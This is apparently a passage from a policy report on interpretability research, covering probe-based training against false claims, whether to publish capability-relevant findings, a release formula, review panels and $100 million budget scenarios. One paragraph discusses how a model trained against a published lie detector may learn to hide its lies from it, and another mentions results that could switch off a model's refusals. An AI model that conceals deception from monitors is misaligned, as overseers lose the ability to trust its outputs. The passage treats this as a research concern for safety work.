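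### Training models with interpretability

Researchers also use interpretability to improve models directly. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) collects more than 200 papers relevant to making models safer, more capable or more efficient in this way, including work on reasoning, foreign languages and cheaper training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes early successes in using activations and attention to guide reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards. The number of papers shows that many people are trying this, but not that the gains are large or hold for frontier models.

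Some of the best-measured gains come from Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to make the 12-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 produce fewer false statements. Reinforcement learning normally needs a way to check each answer. A computer can check mathematics quickly, but to check a biography, a person or another AI has to search the web, which is slow and expensive.

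The Goodfire team had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check some of Gemma's claims online. They then trained small probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. In one example, Gemma wrote that the young Grace Kelly had staged plays at her family's estate, "Kylemore Manor". A probe flagged the name, and Gemma added that no such estate existed. Another probe graded the correction, and the team used that grade as the reward in training.

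With the probes running, the trained model made 58% fewer false claims on the test questions and did as well as before on standard benchmarks. Roughly 360 steps of training cost about $2,500, which would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini as the judge.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's summary of the paper, breaks down the 58% reduction. About 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer mistakes by itself, 12.5 from fixing individual claims, and 35 from mid-answer corrections that made the model more careful in the rest of the answer. Such corrections gave Gemma a 24.9-point reduction without any extra training. So a developer who used the trained weights without the probes would see an improvement of about 10%.

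The result is both a safety gain and a capability gain, because a model that invents fewer facts is more honest and also a better product. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports another result that is harder to describe as a safety gain. The company gave a materials-design model feedback from the model's own internals, and it produced about 30% more viable candidates.

Interpretability research can also make AI more capable by speeding up debugging. Companies often train a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, and may find afterwards that it has picked up an unwanted habit. In June 2026, Goodfire reported that it could predict which behaviors such a dataset would strengthen before anyone trained on it. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in what the model learned. An engineer could use these predictions to remove flattery or to make a model better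 at persuading people.

Goodfire sells a platform for this kind of work, so it has a commercial interest in these figures. But in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's leaders call their training methods immature and say that developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet.

### The argument over publishing

Safety researchers began seriously debating publication in early 2023, shortly after H3 appeared. Two of them proposed weighing each result separately. They expected the most useful findings for safety to also be the most useful for capability, since both depend on understanding the system. They suggested publishing low-risk work widely and showing riskier work first to a few trusted people and organizations. They also thought most of the risk would come from a few decisions, so publishing five minor results without harm wouldn't show that a sixth,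 major one was safe.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asked researchers to be ready to keep a result private if it could significantly advance the most capable systems. They could share it within a network of people from different organizations who had promised not to use it for that purpose. Soares didn't think the field was close to such results in 2023, and he accepted that secrecy would slow the field down. But he expected interpretability to start producing serious capability gains before it was good enough to make AI safe.

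Others replied that interpretability research had so far done almost nothing to make AI more capable. They said most progress had come from larger models and from trial and error, and hardly any from understanding particular networks. They added that far more people worked on capability than on interpretability, so a published paper would make a much bigger difference to interpretability. One researcher suggested deciding individual cases by testing a model's general ability and its safety before and after applying a new method, to see which had changed.

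That reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Nvidia's models and Goodfire's experiments are real spillovers, though modest compared with the gains from scale. AI companies also rarely explain how they train their newest models, so the lack of published examples is weak evidence of what they do internally. And interpretability may have contributed little to both capability and safety because it was immature, in which case its past record can't show what would happen if it succeeded.

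One reader replied to Soares with a different argument for openness, comparing interpretability tools to cars and programming libraries, which improved through thousands of small changes by the people who used them. The reader argued that a secret tool would miss most of those improvements, and would accept AI advancing by an extra six months over five years if everybody could then look inside their models. Somebody who thought safety research badly needed those six months could agree that openness improves the tools and still reject the trade.

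### A simple release rule

A reviewer could make this trade explicit by publishing a result only if

p × S > w × q × C

S is how many months of work publication would save safety researchers if they built on the result, and p is the chance that they would. C is how many months sooner more capable AI would arrive if developers used the result, and q is the chance that they would use it but would not have done so without the publication. The weight w is the number of months of safety work needed to make up for more capable AI arriving one month sooner.

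Suppose a team has found out why language models lose track of instructions in long documents. Publication has a 50% chance of saving safety researchers four months, so the left side is 0.5 × 4 = 2. It also has a 20% chance of bringing more capable AI forward by one month, and the reviewer sets w at 5, so the right side is 0.2 × 1 × 5 = 1. The left side is larger, so the team should publish.

If developers are further from finding the answer themselves than the reviewer thought, q might be 60%. With the other values unchanged, the right side becomes 3, and the team should not publish openly.

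The reviewer can compare other options in the same way. Suppose sharing the result with a trusted group keeps 60% of the safety benefit and 25% of the risk. The table shows the net benefit in months of safety work.

| Option | If q is 20% | If q is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Publish openly | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Share with a trusted group | +0.95 | +0.45 |
| Tell nobody | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can estimate these quantities accurately, so the rule mainly helps reviewers find out what they disagree about. For example, two reviewers who both expect a one-month acceleration may disagree only about w. A funder that welcomes faster AI would set w at zero or below and publish everything. DARPA, whose AI Forge program asks teams to use a permissive open-source license, may be closer to that position.

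The value of q also depends on how many others are working on the same problem. Two groups published similar work on sparse autoencoders within weeks of each other in 2023, so either could have withheld its results without delaying developers much. An unusual idea from a single team would deserve more care before release.

Some researchers argue that if a project looks likely to produce something too dangerous to publish, the team should usually do other research instead. A public funder can ask about this when it reads the proposal, before it has paid for results that must be kept secret. But induction heads came from open-ended research into how Transformers work, so any review of proposals would miss some spillovers.

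### How groups release results

Most academic groups post a preprint, a paper that hasn't been through peer review, and put their code online. This takes days instead of the months it takes to publish in a journal. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years. Few interpretability researchers write more than that, but a central institute would have to spread its submissions among its staff, and some people might save their submissions for new findings instead of replications.

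Replication is the main scientific benefit of openness. Goodfire replicated Anthropic's circuit-tracing method on a simple behavior of GPT-2, its ability to tell when one number is greater than another. The method worked, but the results hinted that different versions of it may divide the same computation into different parts. Outsiders needed a full description of the method to find this. Barez and colleagues make such checks easier by publishing code notebooks that reproduce important findings from the papers they survey.

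Outsiders can check more when a developer also releases training data and checkpoints. A harmful behavior appeared in the open OLMo 2 models during one stage of their training. Because checkpoints from before and after that stage were public, Goodfire could trace the behavior to particular training examples, remove or relabel 30,000 of them, and repeat the training. Ai2, the nonprofit that develops OLMo, describes a similar project on a later version. Releasing data and checkpoints also helps anyone who wants to make the models more capable.

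Anthropic has said that it considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI development, and has a formal review for difficult cases. It has declined to explain in detail what it regards as safe, since the explanation could reveal sensitive information. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell how strict the review is or what it has stopped.

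A company that builds frontier models can also withhold a result from its competitors and still use it, a weakness of company secrecy that the release rule doesn't address. AI then advances faster without the public getting the safety benefit. Soares's network would avoid this only if its members kept their promise not to use what they learned. A public institute that doesn't train frontier models would have less temptation to use what it withheld.

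Trusted groups have to stay small. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking a result in a given year, a group of ten has an 18% chance of at least one leak, and a group of 50 has a 64% chance. Members also change jobs, and a researcher who joins an AI company will still remember the idea even if they leave the documents behind. A small group may also exclude the people who would have found a mistake, and students and researchers in other countries are the least likely to be invited.

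Delay is sometimes a good compromise. Software security researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly. The same practice would suit an interpretability result that showed how to switch off a model's refusals, because the developer could use the time to fix the weakness, at least if the model's weights weren't public. Delay is less useful for a cheaper training method, which doesn't become safer with time. Delay can also do lasting harm, as Celera's temporary restrictions on gene data did.

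A better argument for keeping some tests secret is that a developer with a published lie detector can train a model until the detector stops reacting, and the model may have learned to hide its lies rather than to stop lying. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The probes also kept working on the trained model, which is encouraging, but this was one behavior in one fairly small model.

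Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. The essay acknowledges that this split could fail if both sets rely on the same assumption about how networks represent things. A public body could keep a few detectors private for testing, as the organizers of the lie-detection contest did with their data. It could publish each detector once it had a replacement, so that other researchers could eventually check them all.

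### One review panel or many?

A central body could send every risky result to the same panel, which would apply one standard, gain experience and notice when two harmless-looking papers would be dangerous together. Scattered teams each decide for themselves what to release, so if several of them make the same discovery, the least cautious team determines whether it becomes public.

Wrongly withholding useful findings matters too. Suppose two groups independently make the same 100 findings, five of which would do more harm than good if published, and any reviewer is wrong 10% of the time. If each group decides for itself, a harmful finding gets out when either group is wrong (19% of the time), and a useful finding stays hidden only when both are wrong (1%). On average, about one harmful finding is published and about one useful finding is withheld. A single panel makes each mistake 10% of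 the time, so on average it publishes 0.5 harmful findings and withholds 9.5 useful ones.

| Who decides | Harmful findings published | Useful findings kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| Each group | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One panel | 0.50 | 9.50 |

The panel prevents about half a harmful publication and withholds more than eight additional useful findings. It is worthwhile only if one harmful publication does more damage than losing 19 useful findings. If the panel's experience halved its error rate, that threshold would fall to about five findings. In practice the groups would often make the same mistakes, which would narrow the difference between the two systems. When only one group makes a finding, the two systems do equally well if their reviewers are equally accurate.

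The known spillovers from this research into AI capabilities have been gradual, and most needed years of further work by other people, so a panel that reviewed every result before release would probably withhold too much. It would make more sense for teams to publish ordinary work freely and consult the panel only about results that improve a model's general abilities or make training much cheaper. Someone who believes that a single insight could lead to dangerous AI would still want the panel to review everything.

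Wrongly keeping a result secret can also be dangerous in itself. Suppose the central body develops a lie detector, believes it is reliable and shares it only with regulators. The detector works on the body's own examples but misses the lies of models trained differently. The public lie-detection contest exposed a similar failure, and everyone could learn from it. If no outsider can test the detector, regulators may go on approving models whose lies it misses.

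Theft would be worse than either publication or successful secrecy in one respect, because the thief would get the capability gain and safety researchers would get nothing. In the earlier example with q at 60%, the harm from added capability was 3. A 20% chance of theft would lower the value of telling nobody from 0 to −0.6, if the thief could do as much with the result as all developers combined. A single thief would probably do less. But a central archive would be a much more attractive target than one university group's files, because it would hold every result that experts had judged too powerful to publish.

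The body could limit these drawbacks by withholding as few results as possible, and only for a short time. The panel would have to write down why it was withholding a result, and a team with no part in the original work would have to reproduce that result. The panel would release each result after a year unless it renewed the restriction, since by then somebody else might have published the same idea. The body could also announce how many results it was withholding without describing them. If the number kept growing, its funders would know to ask whether the panel had become too cautious or the research too dangerous.

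## What would $100 million buy under each model?

A funder with $100 million for interpretability over five years could compare the five forms of organization by how many people and how much computing the money would buy under each. The comparison would show what each plan costs and what it would have to leave out, though it can't predict discoveries. The simplest way to make it is to divide the budget by prices that agencies and planners have published.

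| What the funder buys | Published price | What $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge projects | Up to $1.5 million each for one year, computing extra | 66 projects |
| An X-Lab at the maximum rate | $50 million a year | 2 years of one lab |
| Grants the size of NDIF's first | $9 million over about four years | 11 grants |
| Typical NSF computing grants | $150,000–250,000 a year for 3–4 years | 142 grants at the midpoint |
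| The proposed CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | About 0.3% of the plan |

The estimate of 142 open grants comes from NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*, the call for its current computing program. A midpoint grant is $200,000 a year for three and a half years, or $700,000. The smallest typical grant would cost $450,000 and the largest $1 million, so $100 million would fund 100 to 222 grants. NSF expects to make 400–600 awards from up to $280 million a year, an average of $467,000–700,000 each, so 142 may be slightly low.

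Some of these purchases would make little sense. There is no need for eleven copies of NDIF, whose GPUs come from a separate project, DeltaAI, according to Northeastern University. The CERN for AI that Juijn and colleagues propose could run for three to four days on $100 million, counting one euro as one dollar. An X-Lab could last ten years instead of two if it received $10 million a year, the bottom of the range that Rock-Torcivia reports, and passed NSF's reviews.

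### What people and GPUs cost

The H100, an Nvidia data-center GPU with 80 GB of memory, is a convenient unit of computing power because several firms track its rental price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October completed rentals from specialist cloud companies averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The calculations below use $3 an hour, so running one H100 continuously for a year costs $26,280.

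That price could be badly wrong within five years. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. Prices also vary between sellers. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists rates from $1.49 at Vast.ai to $6.98 at Microsoft Azure.

Engineers are expensive because AI companies compete to hire them. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability* offers a base salary of $315,000–560,000 plus equity for people with at least five to ten years' experience building software. The job board Fast AI Jobs, which carried Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), gives a median of $300,000 for the 89 research engineer jobs with a stated salary. If benefits, office space and administration add an assumed $100,000 to that median,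 an engineer costs $400,000 a year. The comparable figure at the Lean FRO is about $330,000.

University researchers cost much less. Pay and benefits might average $100,000 a year across students, postdocs and part of a professor's time, though this is also an assumption. The university then adds overhead, which Granted AI's *The 15% Cap That Almost Broke University Research* says is usually 50–60% of most direct costs at major research universities. A 55% rate would bring the total to $155,000.

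In May 2025 NSF tried to limit overhead to 15%, but a court struck the policy down. NSF has since withdrawn it to comply with a law that, as Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* explains, keeps the rates universities had negotiated for 2024. If the funder spent all $100 million on university researchers, it would get 645 researcher-years at 55% overhead and 870 at 15%. Buildings would cost the same at the lower rate, so universities would have to cover the difference with other money.

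### The same budget, five ways

For a fair comparison, each plan has to pay for its own GPUs from the $100 million. The conversion is then

staff-years = money for staff / yearly cost per person

GPU-hours = money for GPUs / $3

The split between staff and GPU spending is an assumption in every row. The calculation also leaves out inflation, the funder's administrative costs and any overhead on GPU rental.

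| Form | How the funder divides the money | Staff-years | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA-style program | 55 one-year projects, each with $1.5 million for staff and $300,000 for GPUs | 532 | 5.5 million |
| Open grants | 142 grants, each with $600,000 for staff and $100,000 for GPUs | 550 | 4.7 million |
| FROs | Two teams of 20 for five years, each with $40 million for staff and $10 million for GPUs | 200 | 6.7 million |
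| Shared platform | 15 engineers for five years ($30 million) and $70 million for GPUs | 75 | 23.3 million |
| CERN-style facility | 20 permanent staff ($40 million), a secure site ($25 million) and $35 million for GPUs | 100 | 11.7 million |

If it also had to cover computing, $100 million would fund 55 AI Forge projects instead of 66. Each project would have enough money to support nearly ten university researchers for a year.

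An open grant would pay for about one researcher and one H100 for three and a half years. The clearest weakness of spending the whole budget on small grants is that a researcher who wanted to study a 70-billion-weight model would have to rent at least two H100s for part of the time.

The two FROs provide 200 staff-years. An X-Lab that spent $50 million a year in the same proportions would provide the same number by employing 100 people for two years. But the field is so small that one lab would have trouble hiring 100 experienced researchers at once. It could more easily hire software engineers from outside the field, but a two-year lab doesn't have time to train them.

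The platform could run 533 H100s continuously. Their combined memory could hold about 20 models with a trillion weights each, though experiments would need some of that memory. Its 15 engineers would keep the service running, but someone else would have to pay the researchers who used it. By contrast, NSF plans to spread about $100 million across regional AI infrastructure hubs, with typical budgets of $4–12 million each over five years.

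The estimate in the CERN-style row is the least certain because nobody has built a secure site for studying closed models and published what it cost. As with the platform, home institutions would pay most researchers' salaries.

### What the totals leave out

The first two rows have the most staff-years mainly because students and postdocs are cheap to employ. A first-year doctoral student counts the same as an engineer with ten years' experience, although probably only the engineer could make a trillion-weight model run reliably across 25 GPUs.

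Slow hiring would also reduce the work done under some models more than others. If every AI Forge team filled its posts three months late, the 55 projects would provide 399 staff-years instead of 532, and about $21 million would be left unspent when their 12 months ended. A five-year FRO could make up the time later. NSF pays X-Lab teams only after they complete each milestone, so they would also need savings. A team of 20 paid quarterly would need about $2 million to cover its staff for the first three months.

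Some of the software and services built with five years of funding would also cost money to maintain after the funding ends. A foundation with five engineers could maintain the two FROs' tools for about $2 million a year. The platform would still need $20 million a year to stay the same size, and if it had rented its GPUs, it would have none when the funding ended. Small grants would have the lowest ongoing costs, largely because nobody has promised to maintain what they produce.

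GPUs may also be unavailable at the listed price. SemiAnalysis shows on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, also from SemiAnalysis, reports that those who had them wouldn't give them up, and that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A one-year project that began that February and relied on short rentals could have lost its first three months.

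A large buyer can protect itself with a long contract. At $2.35 an hour, a contract costs a third less than October's median advertised price of $3.53, although the two prices are from different months. But the buyer also pays for idle hours, so the contract is cheaper only if the GPUs are busy at least 67% of the time (2.35 / 3.53). A platform with hundreds of users might keep them that busy, but a professor with one student probably wouldn't.

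None of the five budgets includes internal access to closed models, because companies don't advertise a price for it. Their ordinary services provide only text, so a funder couldn't use them to patch activations even if it spent the full $100 million. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the price of using AI models has plunged this year, partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, while GPU rents have risen. Research that only needs a model's replies is therefore becoming cheaper, and research on activations more expensive.

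### A mixed portfolio

A funder could combine three of the forms so that each provides something the others lack. The amounts below are one reasonable choice among many.

- A shared platform gets $30 million. Six engineers cost $12 million over five years, and $18 million rents 6 million GPU-hours, or 137 H100s running continuously. They could just hold the weights of five trillion-weight models, or two such models with plenty of room for smaller ones and for experiments.
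- A tool-building team gets $25 million. Ten engineers cost $20 million, and $5 million rents 1.7 million GPU-hours for jobs such as training sparse autoencoders.
- Small grants get $40 million. The platform supplies the computing, so the money can all go on people. It pays for 100 grants of $400,000, or 258 researcher-years.
- Tests and upkeep get $5 million. Six contests on the scale of the lie-detection one would cost up to $1.8 million. The remaining $3.2 million could maintain five tools for two years at the $280,000 a year that biology's software awards provide.

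In total, the portfolio provides 338 staff-years and 7.7 million GPU-hours. That is 39% fewer staff-years but 62% more GPU-hours than open grants alone would buy. The GPUs are also in one place, so they can hold very large models. A grantee could test an idea about neurons on a trillion-weight model without first obtaining 25 GPUs.

The tool team is the easiest part to make smaller. Cutting it from ten engineers to five would free $10 million for 25 more grants. If the ten-engineer team had to pay everyone $560,000, the top of Anthropic's range, its staff would cost $33 million instead of $20 million, and the extra $13 million would mean 32 fewer grants. NSF makes each X-Lab team submit a small, a medium and a large budget before it decides on the main award. An interpretability funder could ask the tool team for the same to make these tradeoffs clear.

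### If GPU prices or company access change

GPU rental prices could rise or fall. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that, according to brokers, some AI start-ups are quietly trying to shed capacity, which could lower prices. New shortages could raise them again. Prices of $1.50 and $6 an hour are close to the lowest and highest that IntuitionLabs lists today.

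Companies might also agree to let outsiders run experiments on the internals of closed models. Suppose they supplied the machines, and the funder paid $20 million for an access office to vet researchers, check experiments and run secure rooms. That figure is a guess, based on eight staff for five years plus $4 million for everything else. The shared platform could then need half as many GPU-hours, since some of the work on very large models would move to the companies.

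In each case, the numbers of engineers and the $5 million for tests and upkeep stay the same, and small grants get whatever money is left. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| GPU price per hour | Companies supply internal access? | Platform | Tool team | Access office | Small grants | Researcher-years from grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | No | 21.0 | 22.5 | 0 | 51.5 | 332 |
| $3.00 | No | 30.0 | 25.0 | 0 | 40.0 | 258 |
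| $6.00 | No | 48.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 17.0 | 110 |
| $1.50 | Yes | 16.5 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 36.0 | 232 |
| $3.00 | Yes | 21.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 29.0 | 187 |
| $6.00 | Yes | 30.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 97 |

Without company access, a rise in the price of a GPU-hour from $3 to $6 would use up more than half of the money for small grants. The funder would probably prefer a smaller platform. Halving the platform's GPU-hours would return $18 million to the grants, bringing them to $35 million, but the platform could then hold only two models of a trillion weights each at a time, with some room for experiments.

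The access office costs the grants 100 researcher-years when GPUs are cheap and only 13 when they are expensive, because it saves the platform 3 million GPU-hours that are worth more at the higher price. It would pay for itself at

$20 million / 3 million hours ≈ $6.67 an hour

At any lower price, the funder has to decide whether experiments on closed models are worth hiring fewer researchers. If the companies charged for computing too, the cost would depend on the size of their models, which they generally keep secret.

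The funder shouldn't commit all the money at the start, because neither GPU prices nor company access can be predicted over five years. It could sign one-year GPU contracts and award the small grants in yearly rounds. If a company offered access in the third year, the funder could pay for the office by shrinking the remaining rounds, without cutting existing grants.
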